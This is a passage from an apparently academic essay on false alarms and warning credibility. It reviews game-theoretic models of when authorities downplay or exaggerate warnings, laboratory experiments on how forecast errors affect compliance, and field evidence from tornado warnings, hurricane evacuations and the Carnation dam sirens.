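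The model is a repeated version of Bayesian persuasion, so the agency commits to its warning policy in advance. The agency has to weigh the response it gets today against its ability to get one later. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* solves for the best policy exactly:

- With a low reputation, the agency downplays the risk, and it downplays more as its reputation improves.
- With a moderate reputation, it discloses everything it knows.
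- With a high reputation, it sometimes exaggerates, and it exaggerates more as its reputation gets worse.

In the running example, an authority can hide more as people begin to trust it, or exaggerate more as they begin to doubt it. Suppose the authority publishes its rule and follows it, but neither it nor the residents know whether its detector has a precision of 0.8 or is useless. The authority's reputation is the probability residents assign to the detector working. If the authority issues orders only after threat signals, residents obey when its reputation is above about 25%.

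At a reputation of 20%, residents will ignore an order today, so the authority loses nothing today by suppressing one. It needs to raise its reputation past 25% by the next occasion, and a safe occasion without an order will do that. If it issues an order after every threat signal, the chance of such an occasion is about 56%. Suppressing about a third of its orders raises that chance to about 70%. Each silence is then weaker evidence of a good detector, but still just strong enough to lift the reputation past 25%. At a reputation of 23%, the authority needs only a slight improvement, so it can suppress nearly three quarters of its orders and has an 88% chance of being believed next time. It therefore suppresses a larger share of its orders as its reputation rises toward 25%.

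Exaggeration protects the authority's reputation by making a false alarm weaker evidence about its detector. At a reputation of 43%, residents obey today's order, but a false alarm under the selective rule would leave the authority's reputation below 25%. If the authority also issues orders after 3% of quiet signals, a false alarm leaves its reputation just high enough for residents to obey again. The authority has to exaggerate more when its reputation is lower, issuing orders after 13% of quiet signals at a reputation of 38%.

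Between about 25% and 36%, the authority does best to report what it sees. Suppressing an order would waste one that residents would have obeyed, and exaggerating enough to protect its reputation would lead them to ignore today's order.

These figures account only for the next occasion, while *Warning Against Recurring Risks* accounts for all later ones. Its results also hold when the agency's advance information is imperfect, when some disasters occur without warning, and when receivers differ.

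The theory may explain the WHO's caution in early 2020. Critics had accused the organisation of overreacting to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which turned out milder than many had feared, and an agency with a damaged reputation might hold back so that people believe its later warnings. But an agency that simply lacked evidence, or wanted to avoid offending a member state, would have delayed too. Another explanation is fear of embarrassment. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expect to be blamed as alarmist if nothing happens. This motive is self-protection, whereas the agency in the model holds back so that people will respond to its next warning.

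The model's agency also gains nothing from deception, because the stakeholder knows how often the agency downplays and exaggerates, and allows for that. A real agency that secretly suppressed warnings might do better for a time, but it would lose much more if someone published its files.

### When the warning changes the outcome

Residents can learn from a false alarm only if they can recognise one. This is easy with a storm, because they will see whether it arrives whatever they do. In other settings, the advice affects how much people find out. A bank that follows advice not to lend to a firm may never learn whether the firm would have repaid. Camara and Dupuis, in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, show that an expert who cares about reputation can exploit this by choosing advice partly according to how well the audience will be able to check it.

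Terrorism raises a harder problem because an attacker may hear the warning and wait. After one holiday weekend passed without the attack the US government had warned of, David Maxwell, a retired Special Forces colonel, rejected the charge that officials had cried wolf. He argued that the warning may have prevented an attack by putting police, guards and the public on alert. He could be right, but an agency that warned at random could make the same argument after every uneventful weekend.

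How much an uneventful warning should count against the agency depends on how often warnings deter attackers. Suppose someone plans an attack on a fifth of occasions and the agency warns only after a threat signal. The public thinks the detector is equally likely to be a working one, which is right 80% of the time whether or not an attack is planned, or a useless one, which is right half the time. If warnings never deter attackers, a warning with no attack after it cuts the odds that the detector works to 40% of their previous value. If warnings always deter attackers, it cuts the odds only to 64%. They still fall because a useless detector gives more threat signals overall. If warnings always deter attackers, then after three uneventful warnings people who allow for deterrence should put the chance that the detector works at about 21%, while people who ignore it would put the chance at about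 6%.

#### Deterred attacks that look like false alarms

Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, model a game between a defender and a terrorist that continues over time. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side loses, the other gains. The defender can warn the public, at a cost, and the terrorist can attack or postpone the attack. When a warning works and no attack comes, the public may mistake it for a false alarm and respond less to later warnings.

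Even a competent government that doesn't use its warnings for political gain faces a dilemma. Lowering the alert gives the terrorist an opportunity, but if the government keeps it high, the public tires of it. Bakshi and Pinker find that the prospect of false alarms leads either to prolonged warnings or to more attacks at lower warning levels.

One recommendation is for governments to decide on warnings and security deployment separately. A government can then send more police to railway stations without issuing a public warning, which avoids making people less willing to respond to later ones. It loses that freedom if each rise in the alert level automatically brings out more guards and each fall withdraws them.

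Counterintuitively, a terrorist who is more willing to attack may attack less often, and a higher cost of issuing warnings can lead the defender to issue more of them. But in the Evacuation Game, a higher order cost either reduces the number of orders or doesn't change it. A terrorist, unlike a storm, can adjust to the defender's costs, so a fee that reduces hurricane warnings might increase terrorism warnings.

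#### How delay can help

*Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) presents a model in which an adversary who waits can make both the expert who gives warnings and the decision maker who hears them better off. In each period, the expert receives a noisy private signal about whether an attack is feasible, then sends the decision maker a free message. The expert wants the decision maker to take precautions now but also wants to be believed later. The adversary can damage the expert's credibility by delaying a feasible attack.

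Because of the delays, even a well-founded warning may end without an attack, so the decision maker tires of warnings sooner. But an expert who expects this has less credibility to spare and is less tempted to exaggerate. Kolb and Conitzer show that this weaker temptation can outweigh the decision maker's added weariness, bringing the two sides' interests closer together and leaving both better off.

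They also find cases in which the expert and the decision maker both benefit from the expert's ability to exaggerate. An exaggerated warning can prompt the decision maker to defend more, which gives the adversary more reason to wait. If attacking never becomes worthwhile for the adversary, the decision maker is as well off as if an attack had never been feasible.

The two models differ in whether an adversary's delay can improve warnings. In *Crying about a strategic wolf*, the expert is tempted to exaggerate, so a threat to its credibility can usefully restrain it. Bakshi and Pinker concentrate on the public's misreading of successful warnings, which only hurts the defender. Whether a patient adversary makes a warning system better or worse therefore depends partly on how much the authority already exaggerated. A security agency whose budget grows with public fear might benefit from some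 restraint, but one whose warnings were already accurate would only lose listeners.

### Residents who judge by results

Most of these models assume that people know the authority's rule for issuing warnings, or the possible rules, and apply Bayes' rule to everything they see. *A model evaluating effect of disaster warning issuance conditions* (Uchida, 2012) drops that assumption. In its simulation of landslides after heavy rain, residents judge each decision by how it turned out. If they left and no landslide hurt anyone, they count leaving as a mistake, even if leaving looked sensible at the time.

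The local authority automatically issues an alert, an evacuation advisory or an evacuation order, depending on the day's rainfall. Only the 0.5% of days with rainfall of at least 100 on the model's scale count. A resident has a separate probability of leaving for each kind of warning. That probability rises if a harmful landslide follows the warning, falls if none does, and doesn't change on days without a warning.

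Leaving costs 0.05. Staying through a landslide costs 10 or 20, depending on its severity. Uchida simulated 50 years for 10,000 residents under three sets of trigger levels:

| Trigger levels | Advisory issued at | Order issued at | Average cost per resident | Variance of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 120 | 130 | 6.43 | 18.03 |
| Tight | 150 | 200 | 4.72 | 12.12 |
| Optimised | 137 | 152 | 4.67 | 5.13 |

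Under the loose triggers, residents' costs were 36% higher than under the tight ones, although a landslide was less likely to strike before a warning was issued. Uchida attributes the difference to residents who disregarded inaccurate warnings and concludes that triggers should be neither too loose nor too tight.

The case against loose triggers is stronger than the case against tight ones. The optimised triggers lowered the average cost by only 0.05, little more than the chance variation expected with 10,000 simulated residents. Their main advantage is that costs varied much less, because residents were rarely caught at home by a landslide.

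The simulation also doesn't isolate the effect of experience. Residents' initial willingness to leave already depends on how accurate the triggers are, so under loose triggers they were less inclined to leave even before any false alarm. Uchida found that making residents learn faster hardly changed the costs, but tested this only with the tight and optimised triggers. The loose triggers would have been the better test because they produce the most false alarms. Uchida acknowledges that the costs are also assumptions. If leaving cost $200, they would imply that a landslide causes $40,000 or $80,000 of harm, far below the $1.5 million in the running example.

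#### What depends on full rationality

If threats are rare, even an ideal warning system can fail when residents judge it by whether its past orders came true. Suppose a false alarm halves a resident's probability of leaving, and a correct order halves the probability of staying. A resident who starts with an 80% probability of leaving falls to 40% after one false alarm and 10% after three in a row. In the long run, the average probability of leaving equals the share of orders that come true, however fast residents learn.

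In the running example, a selective authority's orders come true once in 500 times, so in the long run only about 0.2% of these residents would leave. They would give up nearly all of the $394 per occasion that obedience is worth to them. Residents who used Bayes' rule and knew the authority's plan would obey every order. A false alarm therefore does no harm to a well-understood authority only if residents judge it by its decision rather than by the result.

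A Bayesian resident notices when an authority could have issued an order and didn't, so silence can restore trust. The residents in Uchida's model learn nothing on a day without a warning. Only a disaster after a warning can restore their willingness to leave, so an authority that has lost their trust can't regain it by issuing warnings more selectively.

*Warning Against Recurring Risks* recommends that an authority exaggerate in some cases to protect its reputation. This works because people who know that the authority exaggerates give less weight to each false alarm. It is the riskiest advice for an authority whose residents simply count false alarms, since they would see more of them and comply less. Downplaying is less dangerous for compliance because it produces fewer false alarms, but it also leaves people without warnings that some of them would have followed.

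In Bakshi and Pinker's model, warning fatigue requires some error by the public. It is strongest when people forget that a warning can prevent an attack, and a government could reduce it by showing evidence of plots it has disrupted. The trade-offs involving future credibility that Sobel, and Kolb and Conitzer, describe require senders who plan ahead and receivers who remember what they were told and consider why they were told it.

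If an authority sets a low threshold for ordering evacuations, residents become less likely to comply, whether they reason from the authority's incentives, update their opinion of it using Bayes' rule, or just remember their last unnecessary evacuation.

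## How the predictions compare with experiments and field data

The game makes three predictions that data could contradict. People should comply less when a larger share of an authority's orders are false alarms, and more when they know that its detector is precise. If the authority's rule for issuing orders is held fixed, people who find it harder to act should also comply less. The rule has to be fixed because the authority in the running example issues more orders when leaving becomes easier, which cancels the effect.

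False alarms are hard to study when threats are rare. In the running example, 99.80% of orders are false alarms if the authority issues them only after threat signals, and 99.95% are if it issues them whatever the signal. Whether anyone should obey depends on that small difference, but a resident would need to live through thousands of orders to notice it. Researchers have therefore mostly studied more frequent dangers, such as tornadoes, or simulated dangers in a laboratory.

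### Telling discounting from fatigue

Suppose compliance falls after a run of false alarms. People may be discounting rationally, because the false alarms taught them something about the authority or its detector. Or they may be tired of responding, although an order means what it always did. Several kinds of data could separate the two:

- **Known rules.** If people know the issuing rule and the precision, or trust a probability that comes with each warning, a false alarm teaches them nothing. A drop in compliance then points to fatigue, or to doubt about what they were told.
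- **Timing.** Someone learning about a detector that never changes should care how many false alarms there were, but not when they happened. Fatigue should depend more on the recent ones.
- **Silence.** Safe days without an order should restore a learner's trust. They matter less to someone who only counts wasted trips.
- **Stated beliefs.** Researchers can ask people how likely a threat is after an order. If the answer holds steady while compliance falls, the cause isn't a change in belief.

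Field studies seldom have any of this. Experiments can supply the first two.

### Probabilities against bare recommendations

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play a game 100 times each. In every round, a student faced a possible loss of 100 tokens and could pay to avoid it. The chance of the loss changed from round to round and averaged 50%. Avoiding it cost 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the rest. They split each half into four treatments of 30 students: one saw the chance of a loss in that round, one got only a recommendation to pay or to take the risk, one got both, and one got neither.

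Under the cost-loss rule, a student should pay when the chance of a loss is above 75% if the cost is high, or above 25% if it is low. The recommendations matched this rule exactly, and students were told in the instructions that following the recommendations would earn them the most money on average.

At the high cost, a student with no forecast should take the risk, since the 50% chance of a loss is below the 75% needed to justify paying. Following advice to pay therefore means departing from the default, much like obeying an evacuation order when leaving costs $1,000. At the low cost, the default is to pay, and the forecast is useful because it shows when paying is unnecessary. Bolton and Katok call the default the "status quo" action and departing from it the "siren" action.

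| How often students took the best action | No forecast | Probability | Recommendation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost, when it was best to pay (siren) | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| High cost, when it was best to take the risk | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| Low cost, when it was best to take the risk (siren) | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |
| Low cost, when it was best to pay | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |

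Giving students only a recommendation worked slightly better than giving them a probability when the recommendation matched what they would have done anyway, and much worse when it didn't. Risk aversion can't explain this, because a cautious student should follow advice to pay more readily than advice to take a chance, and students resisted both.

The low compliance is striking because the advice was good. The paper's benchmarks imply that the chances of a loss were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If so, when the cost was high, advice to pay was followed by a loss seven times out of eight. But the students had much less at stake than a family facing a hurricane. On the same assumption, following every forecast instead of ignoring them all would have earned a student only about 31 cents more over the 100 rounds, out of average earnings of $17.

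#### What the students learned from errors

In Bolton and Katok's estimates, each additional wrong forecast cut the odds that a student later took the siren action when it was the best choice. The cut was about 9% in the groups with bare recommendations and about 5% in the groups that saw probabilities. Errors did not significantly reduce compliance with forecasts that favoured the default. Bolton and Katok think students who lost faith in the forecast fell back on what they would have done without one.

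They call this a cry wolf effect, but they count a forecast as a false alarm if it was wrong in either direction. At the high cost, if the chances were spread evenly, about 28 rounds in 100 brought a loss after a forecast that favoured taking the risk, and about 3 brought no loss after a forecast that favoured paying. About nine tenths of the "false alarms" in those treatments were therefore missed threats. The experiment is good evidence that forecast errors in general make people less willing to depart from their default, but weaker evidence that needless orders do.

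The drop doesn't look like rational discounting. The students knew that the advice was the best available on average, so they should have learned nothing from an occasional error unless they doubted the instructions. Even the groups that saw probabilities reacted to errors, although an 80% chance of a loss means that no loss should occur one time in five.

A second study, with 118 students at another university, tested whether an explanation would help. Some learned exactly how the computer compared the cost with the expected loss before giving its advice. The explanation slightly weakened the effect of past errors, but it didn't significantly increase the share of best actions. Showing the probability helped more, and adding the explanation gave no further benefit.

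In both studies, a computer generated the forecasts by a fixed rule. Nobody gained when the students obeyed, so there was no reason to exaggerate. The results therefore test only the receiver's half of the game.

### False alarms on icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, compared the obvious remedy for disbelief, fewer false alarms, with adding a probability. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiment in full. Students at the University of Washington managed a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night in play money, and leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

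Every night the students saw a temperature forecast, and all except a control group also got advice from a computer aid. LeClerc varied how high the chance of a freeze had to be before the aid advised salting. A freeze came on 18 of the 60 nights. In the last two columns, a score of 1 means students made the advised choice no more often than the control group.

| Chance at which the aid advised salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed | Compliance, advice alone | Compliance, probability added |
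|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Raising the trigger from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Including the probability of a freeze in the advice improved compliance and decisions, and probably trust. LeClerc and Joslyn conclude that a modest cut in false alarms achieves little and that authorities would do better to state the probability.

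The conclusion about probabilities is better supported than the one about false alarms. Changing the trigger lowered the share of false alarms only from 68% to 53%, so the experiment couldn't show what a large cut would do. Each cut also led to more missed freezes. With the trigger at 40%, a freeze followed on 11 of the 45 nights (24%) when the aid advised against salting. Salting is worth the cost above 20%, so a student who had only the advice to go on should have salted on those nights too, and the low compliance in that group may have been good judgement.

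In an earlier version of the task, by contrast, the students were plainly too impatient. The aid advised salting whenever it was worthwhile. Almost 60% of its advice to salt proved needless, which was to be expected because salt was so cheap relative to an accident. On average, the students followed the advice for three trials and then stopped. They seem to have judged it by how each night turned out, like the simulated residents who become less willing to leave after each wasted trip.

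With either remedy, the students still did worse than if they had salted every night, which would have cost $1,000 a night. Those with advice alone lost an expected $1,052 a night, and those who also saw probabilities lost $1,002. Following the best advice would have cost $920.

#### When the honest probability is small

PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) announced these results, but its headline is too general. In LeClerc's earlier road experiments, salting was worth the cost when the chance of a freeze was about 17% or higher. Yet when the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, apparently because 20% seemed too low to act on.

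In the running example, the chance of disaster is 0.2% when an order follows a threat signal. A resident who heard that figure might well stay, although the expected loss avoided by leaving is nearly three times the cost of leaving. Bolton and Katok found an advantage for probabilities in a game where it was best to pay only when the stated chance was above a threshold of 25% or 75%, so we can't assume the same advantage for dangers this rare.

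LeClerc proposes giving the odds of an event relative to its usual odds. In the running example, residents would hear that the odds of a threat were four times their normal level. Medical research suggests that relative figures prompt people to take precautions, but sometimes unjustified ones. Leaving at four times the normal odds is worthwhile if the normal chance is 1 in 2,000 and leaving costs $1,000. If the normal chance were 1 in 2 million, the statement could still be true, but leaving would not be worthwhile. Residents would need both the relative odds and the normal chance, or an authority they trusted to weigh them against the cost of leaving.

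### Learning that a forecast exaggerates

The students who salted roads or paid tokens mostly faced a reliable forecaster. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) gave some participants a forecaster that was prone to false alarms. They recruited 2,000 UK residents online and took them through ten imaginary seasons, each either normal or extreme. An extreme season would wipe out a participant's 500 points, worth £5. Before each season, participants saw the probability of extreme conditions, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and stated the most they would pay for full protection. A randomly drawn price then determined whether they bought it, so they had no reason to misstate its value to them.

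For nine seasons, a third of the participants saw accurate forecasts, a third saw forecasts that often overstated the risk, and a third saw forecasts that often understated it. No participant knew how accurate their forecasts were. In the tenth season everyone saw the true risk, so differences in what they offered came from their earlier experience.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Seasons with a false alarm | Seasons with a missed threat | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without one |
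|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 13% | 13% | 330 | 170 |
| Prone to false alarms | 48% | 14% | 305 | 170 |
| Prone to missed threats | 13% | 47% | 349 | 202 |

A history of false alarms lowered the average offer after a warning by 25 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The probability shown in the tenth season had a larger effect, and the group that had seen false alarms responded to it as strongly as the group that had seen accurate forecasts.

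This group had good reason to discount its warnings by much more. The design implies that the warnings gave an average risk of about 70%, but an extreme season followed only about 44% of them. A participant who initially thought the forecasts were equally likely to be accurate or exaggerated in this way would, after a typical run of nine seasons, be about 80% sure that they were exaggerated. If that participant cared only about average winnings, they should then have cut the offer by more than 100 points.

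The participants underreacted to informative false alarms, while Bolton and Katok's students reacted to uninformative errors. A rough habit of trusting a source a little less whenever it is wrong would produce both results, and it is neither full Bayesian learning nor pure fatigue.

The timing of the errors supports the same conclusion. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as those in the last three, as one would expect if people were keeping a tally. Missed threats mattered more when they were recent, which a tally doesn't explain.

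Missed threats also led people who had suffered them to offer more after a warning, perhaps because they had concluded that the forecasts always understated the risk. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had predicted that these people would trust the whole system less and so offer less. An authority's next order after a missed threat may therefore be unusually persuasive, at least for a while.

Offers on a scale from 0 to 500 can reveal changes that a choice between leaving and staying would hide. A small loss of trust may change the decision of a household close to its threshold, but it will not affect what a household far from its threshold does. The same 25-point change in offers could therefore accompany almost no change in compliance in one town and a large change in another.

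### Laboratory tests of the equilibrium reasoning

Testing the predictions about the authority requires a sender who gains from being believed. The experiments on commitment had such senders, and those who were free to say anything sent messages that carried almost no information, as the theory predicts. Other experiments test the refinements.

Brandts and Holt (1992) had people play signalling games with two equilibria, only one of which passes the intuitive criterion. Play moved towards that equilibrium in some games, but towards the other when the payoffs were different. Their later work suggested that this happened because receivers learned what a message meant from whoever sent it in the early rounds, and those weren't always the senders the theory predicts.

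Banks, Camerer and Porter (1994) compared a stricter equilibrium refinement with a looser one in each of a series of games. Players tended to reach the more refined equilibrium for refinements up to divinity. For stricter refinements, the results varied from game to game, and senders didn't seem to follow any single decision rule.

In the running example, the equilibrium with no orders passes the intuitive criterion and divinity, and fails only the stricter D1 test. The laboratory evidence is most favourable to tests that do not rule out this equilibrium, and it gives little reason to think that real players would make the full D1 inference.

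Brandts and Holt's results suggest looking at a town's history. Residents may learn that orders are worth obeying if the first few follow threat signals, but if a faulty siren prompts those early orders, residents may learn to ignore them. The authority may then stop issuing them.

The most distinctive prediction of the cry-wolf equilibrium is that, with a precision of 0.8, raising an order's cost to the authority from $20 to $60 should triple compliance and leave the issuing rate at 68%. An experimenter could test this with pairs of players by changing only the sender's cost. None of the warning experiments described here did so, because a computer issued their warnings. They support the claim that receivers respond to the quality of a warning, but they can't show that authorities over-issue for the reason proposed in the game.

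### Tornado warnings in the field

American tornado warnings are a natural place to look for a cry wolf effect because forecasters issue many of them and about three quarters are false alarms. The National Weather Service also records a false-alarm ratio for each county, the share of the county's warnings that no tornado followed.

Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. This is indirect evidence about compliance, because nobody recorded whether the victims had heard a warning or how they responded.

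For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 residents by telephone within about a month of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. Where the county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. The researchers believed this was the first direct statistical link between false alarms and protective behaviour, but they urged caution about it.

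The result calls for caution, partly because only 11% of the households in the sample responded. The false alarm ratio varied only between counties, so the 804 interviews amount to just 17 comparisons for estimating its effect. The events also ranged from violent tornadoes to false alarms, and the model didn't adjust for that. A county's ratio included the year of the event itself, so a false alarm that people were interviewed about also raised their county's ratio. Those people may have stayed out of the basement because the sky looked harmless rather than because of earlier false alarms.

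#### Confounding

Places with many false alarms also differ from other places in ways that affect what people do, a problem called confounding. A county with frequent storms may get more needless warnings and also have more storm cellars, more practice and more people who moved there because storms don't frighten them. The cellars and practice would hide a cry wolf effect, while the residents' lack of fear would be mistaken for one. For this reason, Hembach-Stunden and colleagues ran an experiment in which a computer assigned people to forecasts, so that a forecast's record was not linked to the kind of person who received it.

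Statistical controls adjust only for differences that researchers have measured. Trainor and colleagues found that people without a family emergency plan were less likely to act, and in one version of their analysis, so were people without children. They could adjust for both factors, but they had no measure of how long residents had watched the sky before deciding.

#### Actual and perceived false alarms

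If false alarms reduce compliance by changing beliefs, people should know roughly how common they are, but most don't. Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10. About 65% chose 1 or 2, although in most of the counties more than half of the warnings were false alarms. With other factors controlled for, the actual share of false alarms didn't predict the rating, and the rating didn't predict whether people took action.

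Nautilus, a science magazine, described a similar finding from surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, published in 2019. Residents were bad at estimating how common false alarms were, and people in areas with many false alarms still took shelter at some of the highest rates.

The actual false alarm ratio might affect people even if they can't report it. Someone may have gone to the basement less readily after each wasted trip without keeping count. But the survey question may also have measured something other than the actual ratio, because people define false alarms differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents what a false alarm is, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35% described a warning that had no justification. Others thought of siren tests or couldn't say. A resident in the second group could sit through ten justified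 warnings without a tornado and truthfully report no false alarms. Many people seem to naturally make the game's distinction between an honest order and an over-issued one, which isn't reflected in the official ratio.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought warnings were often wrong, whether through false alarms or missed events, trusted the weather service less, and that people with less trust said they would be less likely to respond to a future warning. Their data link beliefs to intentions, while Trainor and colleagues' data link official records to behaviour, so the two studies can reach different conclusions about the role of perception without contradicting each other. Higher trust also does not always mean higher compliance. In LeClerc's road experiment, the students who saw probabilities and had the fewest false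 alarms gave the highest trust ratings, but followed the advice less than students with more false alarms.

#### What fewer false alarms cost

The weather service acted on the concern. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that the national false-alarm ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while the share of tornadoes with a warning fell from 75% to 58%.

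The ratio understates the change. For every 100 tornadoes, the figures imply that false alarms fell by a third, from about 200 in 2011 to about 135 in 2015, while tornadoes without a warning rose from 25 to 42. Forecasters therefore missed one more tornado for every four false alarms they avoided.

Trainor and colleagues' estimate suggests that this was a poor exchange if all tornadoes are equally dangerous. If half of the people who hear a warning act on it, a ratio three points lower would raise that share to about 51.5%. But because fewer tornadoes came with a warning, the share of people who got one and acted on it would fall from 37.5% to about 30%. The exchange looks better if the missed tornadoes were mostly weak, and an emergency manager in Minnesota told the Monitor that the weakest ones were the hardest to deal with.

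### Hurricanes and near misses

False alarms should discourage people from following hurricane evacuation orders more than tornado warnings, since going inland is a much greater burden than going to the basement, and a household will therefore tolerate less doubt before deciding to stay. Most of the evidence is against this prediction. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied people who had faced repeated hurricane evacuation orders and found little sign that earlier false alarms kept them at home. LeClerc interprets their results as showing that residents relied on their own tolerance for risk because they felt that official orders didn't take their circumstances into account. An older review of hurricane evacuations found that most people who had left unnecessarily would leave again. However, other researchers have found residents who did cite false alarms as a reason to stay.

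Part of the explanation may be that residents can see why a hurricane order proved unnecessary. They watch the storm on television for days and learn that it turned and came ashore 50 miles away, so they know that the danger was real and that the mayor had a reason for the order. A tornado warning may end with nothing but rain, and the weather service has no regular way of telling people that it was a false alarm, or why. The hurricane's track works like a published detector reading in the game, protecting the authority's reputation for honesty but not the forecaster's reputation for accuracy.

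People often call such a storm a near miss. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, Mackie instead uses the term for an event that came without a warning and could have done harm but didn't. She notes that the public easily confuses near misses with false alarms. The two should have opposite effects on belief. An evacuation order was well founded if the hurricane narrowly spared the town, while an authority that gave no order before such a storm was lucky. Counting every order without damage as a false alarm mixes well-founded orders with groundless ones, which would make any cry wolf effect look weaker than it is.

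Mackie advises authorities to explain why a warning came to nothing, and says that people who understand the cause usually respond as readily the next time. She says that a series of false alarms, unlike a single one, can lead people to treat later warnings as harmless. How much an explanation helps also depends on the cause. It supports the authority's judgement if the storm turned north, but not if a technician set off the siren.

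### The Tolt dam sirens

Residents of Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington state, have heard the second kind of explanation several times. The town lies downstream of a dam owned by the City of Seattle and has sirens to warn residents if the dam fails. In July 2020, a crew working on the system accidentally set off the sirens, which sounded for more than 40 minutes with a recorded message that the dam had failed and everyone should evacuate. People fled, and traffic blocked the roads.

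Nautilus counted eight false alarms in four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on high ground and found that nobody else was coming. Collienne Becker, who had expected to die on that first day, said she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real.

People in Carnation have reason to doubt the warning equipment, but not anyone's motives, because nobody gains from a needless evacuation. Suppose the dam would fail once in 10,000 years. With two false alarms a year, only about one alarm in 20,000 would be real. If staying during a real failure meant a loss of $1.5 million, as in the running example, leaving at each alarm would avert an average loss of about $75. Many people would leave to avoid that loss, and some wouldn't.

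Becker's plan also includes a choice that the game leaves out, which is to check by phone before acting on the alarm. Residents of Carnation have up to an hour before the water arrives, and a phone call takes a few minutes. With that much time, checking first can be the best response to an alarm with a poor record, provided that the lines still work when everyone calls at once. Tornado warnings often leave only minutes, so checking first would be much more dangerous there.
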